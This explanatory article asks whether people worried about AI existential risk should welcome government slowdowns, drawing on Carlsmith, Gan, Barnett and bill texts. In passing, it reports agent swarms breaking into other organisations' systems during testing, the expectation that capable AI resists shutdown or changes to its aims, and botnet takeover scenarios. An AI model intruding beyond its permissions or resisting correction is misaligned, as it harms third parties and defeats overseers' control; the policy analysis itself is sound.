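# Would people worried about existential risk from AI welcome government restrictions that slow it down?

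## The argument and the people it concerns

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many AI researchers, several politicians and the heads of some leading AI companies believe that advanced AI poses such a risk, and some of them want companies to develop it more slowly. When a government restricts the most capable AI systems, it may seem to give these people what they have been asking for, even if officials acted for different reasons. The question became a practical one on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive (the June order) that led the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

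### The risk

People who hold this view have two dangers in mind, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and nobody can stop it. The argument usually starts from the fact that humans dominate other animals because of what human brains can do. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would put humans in the weaker position. *Stop!*, by the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026), compares that position to that of chimpanzees. Many researchers expect a very capable system to resist being switched off or having its aims changed, even if it hates no one, because either would make most aims harder to achieve. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do it for superintelligence. In July 2026 a swarm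 of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, although no one had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Misuse means that the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In the extreme case, a model gives a small group the expertise to design a virus that is both highly contagious and highly lethal, which the group could never have done alone. A government could also use AI for surveillance and indoctrination on a scale that makes its rule permanent, which would count as an existential catastrophe even without killing everyone. Developers try to prevent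 misuse with safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and users look for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get round the safeguards. The two dangers call for different restrictions. Taking a model off the market keeps it away from criminals, but the company that built it may still have it and use it to build the next one.

### The advocates

An existential-risk advocate is anyone who argues publicly that AI poses an existential risk and that policy should respond to it. Such a person may or may not want a slowdown, which is any reduction in the pace of frontier development, from a few weeks' delay to a halt. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now.

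Two documents from 2023 show why the definition has to be this loose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked for more government regulation, independent audits before training and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but no pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, thought the request was far too small and wanted an indefinite pause, since solving alignment might take decades. Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think asking one group to pause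 would solve anything.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Gates, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown, which probably helps explain why such a wide range of people signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, and Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Other critics disliked both documents. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argued that they drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, and she was unimpressed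 by warnings from people who had put billions into building it.

By late 2026 the advocates fell into roughly three camps, with some people in more than one. The most demanding camp wants a halt. Ralston asks everyone building frontier AI to stop before they reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, because nobody has clear evidence that the results would be safe. He accepts that AI will save lives, but says specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, can do that without general superintelligence. This camp also includes the campaign group PauseAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

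Dario Amodei is the best-known member of the camp that wants a slowdown with conditions attached. His version of pacing lets training continue but gives companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, his company, Anthropic, would like the world to have the option of a temporary pause but would not pause by itself, since that would let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

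The remaining camp hopes that a safety-minded developer will stay ahead. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, whose author professes low confidence, briefly describes the idea. A careful company builds a substantial lead, measured by the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. As it gets close to automating AI research, it spends that time on safety work. People who reason this way have cause to dislike a restriction that falls only on the careful company, however much it slows that company down. Amodei partly belongs in this camp. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he thinks its good example influences competitors more when it leads, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade in *On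 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks competitors copy the racing along with the good practices, and that the practices are still woefully inadequate.

The demands had become more specific by the end of the year. In September Anthony Aguirre, writing for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing made at the United Nations but wanted practical measures to follow (*Statement*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to give the US government the authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Anthropic had by then delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human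 control?*. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Supporters of a halt thought this was far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's response that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had by then made some kind of safety law more likely.

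### The argument

With the people in view, the reasoning that would have them welcome government restrictions is easy to write down:

1. Advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe.
2. More time before the most capable systems arrive would lower the chance of one.
3. A government can create that time by restricting frontier models.
4. So anyone who accepts 1 to 3 should welcome the government's restrictions, whatever the motive behind them.

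A user of the discussion forum LessWrong drew this conclusion within days of the June order. In a comment on a post in *philipreal's shortform*, the user declared it "time for anyone who wanted regulation and slowdown to celebrate". The remark may have been partly a taunt, but it is a fair statement of line 4.

Sceptics about existential risk from AI deny line 1. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in, and without that drive much of the case for loss of control fails. But line 1 is a modest claim about what "may" happen. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* repeats. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within ten years, while calling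 the risk from existing models low. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. But even if both estimates are ten times too high, the chance is still around one per cent, which is enough for line 1 to hold.

The advocates first disagree over line 2. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers use it for alignment. On this view, line 2 was false in 2023 but is true today. Critics outside the movement deny line 2 for other reasons. The blogger akmaier, in *What Really Needs a Pause*, points out that a model able to find security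 holes for attackers can also find them for defenders, so taking it away from responsible users may leave everyone less safe.

The most common objection to line 3 in Washington is that American restrictions would let China reach dangerous AI first without delaying it. Some advocates also dispute line 3, but because they think the proposed restrictions are too weak to gain any time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing in Amodei's November proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that case-by-case approval of models can work at all, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. In their view, companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

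That leaves people who accept the first three lines but reject the fourth. Mowshowitz's post on the June order, *American Government Takes Down Claude*, compares the inference to telling someone who complained of a cold house that he may not object when somebody burns it down. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom he quotes, says that "regulation is a high-dimensional space". Both point to a real gap in the argument, since line 3 claims that *some* restriction would create useful time, while line 4 says people should welcome whichever restriction the government imposes. Line 4 follows only if restrictions are more or less interchangeable, or if delay outweighs everything else about them. Few advocates have defended either claim.

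### Three things to welcome in a restriction

Line 4 also treats "welcome" as a single attitude, when a person may have three separate things in view:

- The effect on the pace. Does the restriction delay the development of more capable models, by how much, and for which developers?
- The precedent. What does it make easier for this government, or a later one, to do next?
- The way officials decided. What evidence did they have, what legal authority did they use, and did they hold every company to the same rule?

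One commenter in the LessWrong thread considered all three. They wrote that the June order had lowered their "P(doom)", the forum's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, mainly because of the precedent it set. A government had shown it was willing to take a frontier model offline at short notice, whereas earlier rules, by the commenter's account, had covered only reporting and voluntary testing. The commenter also had some hope that development would slow, because the commercial reward for building more capable models would shrink if governments did the same to other companies and in other countries. After reading a suggestion that the order was retaliation in a quarrel between Anthropic and the administration, the commenter added that, if so, their estimate would rise. This is one anonymous person thinking aloud, but the change of mind is instructive because the only new information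 concerned the government's motive.

Other restrictions might also achieve only some of the three. Suppose a state refuses permits for new data centres because voters are angry about electricity bills. That might slow frontier development a little, and the legislature might decide it through a proper process, but it would set no precedent for treating AI as dangerous. By contrast, if Congress passed Amodei's proposals after proper debate, they would set a strong precedent but, on Yoon's estimate, would hardly slow development.

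The question of who decides also arises when the industry regulates itself. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and he calls the current situation a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing the slowdown is winning the race. Transformer's newsletter article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is similarly divided on the June order. It describes the order as "akin to" the government oversight that many safety advocates had long wanted, but says the government imposed it arbitrarily, after the model was already on sale.

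How much weight each of the three deserves depends partly on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate could reasonably accept a lot of arbitrariness in exchange for two more years of alignment research. The June order kept Fable 5 offline for nineteen days, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and it is much harder to see how a pause that short could justify arbitrariness.

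## Why a delay might lower the risk

If a company waits a year and then trains the same model in the same way, it runs the same risk a year later. Line 2 of the argument therefore depends on what people do during the delay, and on whether they can do it yet.

### What people would do with the time

Most advocates would use a delay for alignment research. This includes work on better training methods and on interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Few people can do this research, and they are slow compared with the AI systems they study. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, hopes that AI systems will do most of it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that even these automated researchers would need time, and that people would first have to make sure the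 systems were safe.

Testing also needs work. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often miss important capabilities, and it is hard to estimate danger from a score. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this complaint in *The Closing Window* (2026). Security matters too, he explains, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, and the weights of the best openly published models take up only about a terabyte. A company would do well to secure its data centres before they hold a model that could kill millions of people.

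Governments would also need time to set up oversight. Carlsmith thinks a company should have to present a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, to a neutral body before it goes further, as operators of nuclear plants do. Companies have to do far less now, and a government would first have to recruit assessors and settle on standards.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares doubt that people of present-day intelligence can solve alignment at all, so they would instead use the time to make some people more intelligent and leave the problem to them. Carlsmith expects any biological version of this plan to take more than a decade, because somebody has to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who must then do the research. A faster version would copy a human brain into software, but he thinks that technology is still far off. Much of the disagreement between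 advocates of a few years' delay and advocates of an indefinite halt comes from these different plans.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith addresses people who accept that AI could destroy humanity but oppose any serious slowdown. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, he writes, then for those scenarios "our plan is to die". He grants that restraint makes matters worse in other scenarios, and that the two kinds have to be weighed against each other. So he mainly calls for "building the brakes", by which he means putting companies and governments in a position to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

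He would rather have a standard for each new level of capability, with a realistic way for a company to meet it and go on, than one long pause after which everyone races again. He thinks governments that cared enough could maintain such a system for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts that they could do so for decades. One reason is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. By an estimate he cites, the amount needed has halved about every eight months, so a limit on computing power alone would become less effective over time.

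A delay of a few years may do a lot of good, because researchers will presumably make the easiest discoveries first. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation of how much a delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 per cent a year. The average person's chance of dying in a given year is about 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would end both risks at once, every year of delay prolongs them. Delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on which of the two risks one counts. He thinks that would be quite easy for the first few years.

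According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would accept a slowdown of a few years at most in a 2026 paper that considers only people alive today. Safe superintelligence might greatly lengthen their lives, but some of them would die waiting for it. Carlsmith replies that ignoring future generations here would be a glaring moral omission, and that Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent for the yearly risk of death is too high.

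Carlsmith concedes that restrictions could have substantial drawbacks. A worldwide limit on AI might put all frontier development into a single project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military power to enforce it, and either would concentrate power dangerously. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states, and progress that built up during a pause might arrive all at once. The world would also stay exposed to other dangers for longer, and some may be growing, since AI is spreading the expertise to make biological weapons. Clumsy restrictions could turn the public against AI safety without making anyone safer. Carlsmith accepts that these drawbacks could one day outweigh the benefits of every available restriction, even while a serious risk from misaligned AI remained. A person can therefore agree with nearly all of his essay and still oppose a particular government order.

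### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if nobody delays, and T the length of the delay in years. The chance of catastrophe after the delay is then

p(T) = p0 × e^(−rT)

where r measures how productive safety work is. If r is zero, the delay achieves nothing. The larger r is, the faster the risk falls, and each further year removes the same proportion of whatever risk is left. With p0 at 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

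| r | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 5 years | Points saved by the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 15.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.8% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 5.2 |

If a year's delay also adds one percentage point of risk from somewhere else, the first year lowers total risk only if 20 × (1 − e^(−r)) is greater than 1, which requires r to exceed about 0.05. With r at 0.3, each of the first six years of delay lowers total risk. The sixth year removes about 1.2 points, but the seventh removes only 0.9, less than the one point it adds. If the added risk is just 0.1 points a year, Carlsmith's figure for other existential catastrophes, r needs to exceed only about 0.005 for the first year to lower total risk.

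The starting risk also matters. Carlsmith criticises advocates who talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1 per cent or less, or who want something close to proof of safety before development continues. With p0 at 1 per cent, r has to exceed about 0.1 to offset that small background risk, twenty times the earlier threshold. As the risk falls during a pause, the case for prolonging the pause weakens long before anyone can prove that the next model is safe.

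By the same formula, with r at 0.3, a nineteen-day delay from the June order would lower the risk by about 0.3 points. Even that reduction assumes that taking Fable 5 offline held up Anthropic's next model for the full nineteen days and that the company's researchers spent that time on alignment.

### Why people disagree about r

Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats this as the central unknown in every proposal to slow AI down. Critics and supporters of a pause often agree that the danger is real and disagree mainly about how much of it such research would remove.

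One reason to think r is low is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, which was Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter. If he is right, r depends on when the pause happens. It was close to zero in 2023, is higher now, and would fall again during a long pause as researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models. Opponents of any pause can go further and argue that people will learn to control more powerful systems only by building them.

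That last step is weaker than the rest. A pause in training stronger models would leave researchers with the strongest existing ones, which they complain of having too little time to understand. The need for frontier models is therefore a good objection to pausing too early or for too long, or to a restriction that takes existing models away from everyone, including researchers. It isn't a good objection to spending a year or two on the models companies already have.

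Other doubts are unrelated to timing. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect think r is tiny for any group of ordinary human researchers, however good their models. They conclude that the delay must be very long, but someone who thinks delay has serious downsides would give up on it given the same low r. It is also hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so a company might spend a pause on both and end up with a stronger model that is no easier to control.

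Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two rest on his belief that current models make safety research far more productive than it used to be. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

### Setting a rule without knowing r

A government has to write its rules before anyone knows r, and Gan asks what it can safely promise in that position. He imagines a company that divides a growing supply of computing power between serving customers, developing stronger models and doing safety research. The safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The government promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than twelve months late, since a foreign rival would have caught up by then.

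Gan's numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In it, companies going at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way. Gan says these numbers are the group's judgements, not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give medians of only 5 to 10 per cent for such an outcome.

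Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no rule can keep the danger under the cap and the delay within a year.

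He then looks for a policy that would work, and has the company spend the first year on safety research alone before developing its models at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development uses an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that value, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had. A government sure of the full assumed productivity could require only seven and a half months of safety work, which would reduce that loss to 4.1 per cent.

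The fall from 75 to 8 per cent depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, so it is not evidence that delay works. Gan chose that productivity to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a well-run system of government caps would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. On that guess, a year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two-thirds of all later danger. In the simple formula, applied to the rate of danger, that is an r of about 1, more than three times the highest value in the table above. The paper does show how much a government would gain by learning the true productivity. The government cannot guarantee the two promises if productivity might be only half what Gan assumes, but it can keep them without giving up much if it is sure of the full value.

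Gan also shows how a slowdown can do harm. Some of the danger comes from each step up to a stronger model, and slower development doesn't change that. The rest comes from having a dangerous model in use, and grows with every month it stays in use. A company that develops more slowly spends longer at each dangerous level. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power used for development from 50 to 7.7 per cent raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in his scenario. So the extra risk in the simple model can come from AI itself as well as from wars and pandemics.

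### When a delay is worth most

Several advocates would save the delay for the period just before AI automates AI research. Models at that point would be much closer to the dangerous ones, so lessons from them would be more likely to carry over. The models could also do much of the safety research. And there may be little time afterwards, because each model would speed up work on the next. In Gan's scenario, companies cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months.

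A country or company may also be able to delay only once. If a rival needs a year to catch up, a leader that pauses for that year while its models are weak has no time left to pause when they are strong. For a similar reason, the blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* doubts that a pause is the right tool. It argues that adjustable limits on the computing power companies use for AI research would give people more time in the critical periods than a pause would.

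A pause can start too late, however. Gan compares twelve-month pauses that start at different points in his 18 months. During each pause, the company moves its development resources into safety. A pause at the very beginning, when AI has just automated software engineering, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. From about month 17, even a short pause of this kind raises the risk, because the company holds a dangerous model while it waits and has little development left to make safer. Starting later helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive in the meantime and half of the earlier knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the best start, in month nine, beats an immediate one by only three percentage points.

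So if these numbers are right, anyone unsure when to delay AI should do it early rather than late once AI has automated software engineering. Gan doesn't model the years before that milestone, and his result assumes that what researchers learn from one model still protects them from much stronger ones. That assumption looks doubtful for the models of 2023 but more plausible for models that are about to automate research, which is the best reason to prefer a delay at that stage to the one the open letter asked for.

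### The benefits people give up

Delay also postpones any benefits of advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, and society decides how many years to use it.

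The answer depends on how much people value a year of life. People in the United States implicitly value one at about six times average annual consumption. This multiple rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money is less useful to them. Jones finds that society should keep using the AI until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare instead levels off towards a maximum, which economists also commonly assume, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

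If the yearly risk doubles to 2 per cent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his table is no basis for recommending a level of risk. His model is more useful for explaining why two people who agree about the danger can disagree about delay. A poor person has more to gain from growth than a rich one, and may reasonably accept more risk.

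The exception is if AI would cure diseases and lengthen lives. Its benefits would then be years of life, like the loss from extinction, and wouldn't shrink in value as people get richer. Jones finds that people might accept a large risk in that case. Bostrom's preference for a short slowdown is based on the same idea.

Jones compares using AI with doing without it, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to include a six-month pause for safety work. He assumes 30 per cent growth with AI and a pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, so r in the formula above is about 0.1 or 0.2. In most of his cases the pause isn't worth the lost growth. It is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either the planner cares a lot about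 the distant future or the pause achieves the larger reduction. However, the pause gains over 3 per cent of the value of the future in the best case and loses around 0.4 per cent in the bad ones. Advocates who give future generations nearly the same weight as the present one will find the pause easier to justify than an ordinary government economist would.

### Keeping the option open

All these calculations concern whether to delay AI development. Barnett's paper, published in August 2026, is about whether governments will still be able to delay it if they decide they must. Someone who thinks the risk is probably small, or that a pause today would be wasted, can still want governments to have that option in five years.

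Barnett argues that governments could supervise the training of a frontier model fairly easily but would struggle to control the model once it existed. Training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while a small cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Even if the developer deleted the model, they could not prove to anyone else that every copy was gone. Barnett applies this argument to any model he calls "catastrophically dangerous", meaning one that could do enormous harm itself, greatly help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. An AI able to automate AI research would count, even if it had never hurt anybody.

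He describes fifteen developments that would make later restraint harder and rates how difficult each would be to undo:

| Reversing it would be | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training good models with less computing power; a new and far cheaper way to build AI, or dangerous abilities gained by running models for longer; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can spread and survive without human help |
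| Difficult | Governments losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; methods for training one model across many small sites; failure to restrict dangerous research; a society that depends on AI; geopolitical upheaval, such as a war between the US and China |
| Possible | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; governments unwilling to enforce an agreement |

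Several of these developments are already under way. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and Google and others publish work on training models across many sites. Barnett thinks nobody will be able to predict the point of no return. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be capable of before they train it. He concludes that governments should prepare early rather than wait for a clear signal.

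For now, he recommends measures short of a halt. Governments should find out where the AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning it. They should keep the number of chip producers small by controlling exports of chipmaking machines, and fund research into ways to check what chips are used for. AI companies should have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and the law should protect whistleblowers. The US and China should start exchanging information about their data centres and the state of their AI.

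Someone worried about existential risk could thus have more reason to welcome a rule about chip records, which delays nothing, than the June order. Barnett says the costs today would be relatively small, and that seems right for record-keeping. It is less obvious for location tracking that owners cannot switch off, or for a policy that steers small companies towards renting from a few very large ones. Carlsmith worries about where such monitoring leads, because he thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly doing forbidden AI research would itself be frightening.

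Barnett's point about invisible thresholds also raises a problem for his plan. A government that is able to slow or halt AI development still has to decide when to do it, and if no one can recognise the dangerous moment, it may wait until that moment has passed. He wants audits and resident inspectors in AI companies partly for this reason, though he admits that existing tests are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

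## Which restrictions advocates ask for

Barnett's measures would enable governments to restrict AI later. Advocates also ask for restrictions that would take effect immediately, at different stages of a model's development and use. A company trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and then sells access to it, usually while training the next one. A strict rule about one stage may not affect the others.

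### Restrictions on release

A recall takes a model off the market after customers have started using it, as the June order did. The developer loses the revenue but keeps the weights, and its researchers can still use the model unless the order also forbids that. If the developer has published the weights, a recall achieves very little because nobody can collect the copies.

One proposed restriction is compulsory testing before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the US Senate, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as an addition). Developers would have to submit these systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over details of how they built them. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.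 The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. It would penalise developers for refusing the tests, but they could still sell a model that did badly in them.

A power to block would let officials keep that model off the market. Anthropic supports giving the government this power by law. In the previous Congress, senators including Angus King and Maggie Hassan proposed a federal reviewer in a bill to establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce.

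None of these rules necessarily slows down training. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and officials take four months to approve it. Meanwhile, the company's engineers can use the model to write code, plan experiments and produce training material for its successor. If the successor takes six months, it will be ready in July regardless of when, or whether, the first model goes on sale. The public would see AI progress slow down, but the company's own systems would keep improving at the old pace. They might improve faster, because a company that isn't serving its newest model to customers has more computing power left for development.

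A limit on release can slow training indirectly, because companies use revenue to buy chips. The LessWrong commenter who welcomed the June order's precedent hoped for this effect. But for this to work, investors would have to believe that governments will keep blocking models, and a four-month review that every company can plan for is unlikely to worry them much.

A limit on release also does little about loss of control, which can happen before a model goes on sale. It would not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, which began with models that OpenAI was testing, or the similar incidents at Meta and Anthropic listed in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during evaluations.

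### Restrictions on training and internal use

In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors, which would restrict internal use directly. The wait would have a modest effect today, because a company could keep using its older models in the meantime. It would matter more once each model did most of the work of building the next. Even if training then took no time at all, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But a company that now needs six months per model produces two a year, so its progress could still become two or three times as fast under the rule. Yoon therefore seems right to complain that Amodei's proposals wouldn't stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

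Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so the company has to wait if officials do nothing. If officials only have the power to block a model, the company may go ahead unless they act. The length of the wait under licensing depends on what officials ask for. Providing a form and a list of test results might take a few weeks. But nobody may yet know how to write a full safety case for a model that can automate AI research, in which case requiring one would amount to a ban until somebody learns. Westover and Sheffield fear that officials will be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous and will approve it anyway.

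A pause above a compute threshold avoids that judgement. It bans training any model with more than a set number of operations, so a company knows before it starts whether a training run is legal. Large training runs are also hard to hide. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

A ban on superintelligence prohibits a kind of system, regardless of how much computing power is used to build it. Its supporters like that it spares most useful AI. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group campaigning for such bans in the UK and elsewhere, says in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that countries can ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors while leaving many specialised systems untouched. The precursors matter because a company can't be sure what a model will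 be able to do until it has trained it, so a law that applied only to finished superintelligence might apply too late. Extending the law to every system that could lead to superintelligence starts to make it look like a general pause.

Sanders has also proposed limiting the supply of computing power. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the effect would build up over several years as they went without the extra capacity they had planned for. It would affect every developer that builds in the United States, including the careful ones.

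| Instrument | Effect on training | Effect on internal use | Some supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a released model | Indirect, through lost revenue | None unless the order says so | Sanders and Casar, as a power of a new department |
| Compulsory testing | Almost none | None | Sponsors of the Risk Evaluation Act |
| Power to block release | Indirect, through lost revenue | None | Anthropic |
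| Wait before a model helps train its successors | Small now, larger once AI automates research | Limits one important use | Amodei |
| Licensing | Large if it covers training and the standard is high | Depends on the terms | Sanders and Casar |
| Pause above a compute threshold | Stops larger runs | None unless the rule says so | Sanders and Casar |
| Ban on superintelligence | Stops work on the prohibited systems | Stops use of those systems | Sanders and Casar, ControlAI |
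| Moratorium on new data centres | Gradual | Gradual | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar appear often in the table because their main bill combines several instruments. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on other advanced systems, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules.

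The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a low threshold for a frontier company. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and 100,000 chips in about three days. Three months on 100,000 chips comes to roughly 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the threshold. The pause would stop every training run of that size and many smaller ones.

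A low threshold also takes longer to become useless. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability kept halving about every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a company training just below 10^25 operations would need a little over three years to match a model that takes 3 × 10^26 today. With the Risk Evaluation Act's threshold of 10^26, it would need about one year. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and on this trend would have to cut it by almost two-thirds each time to keep the abilities of models just below it constant.

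The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose). Unreleased systems could not be deployed either. Models already on sale would apparently remain on sale, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit existing chatbots.

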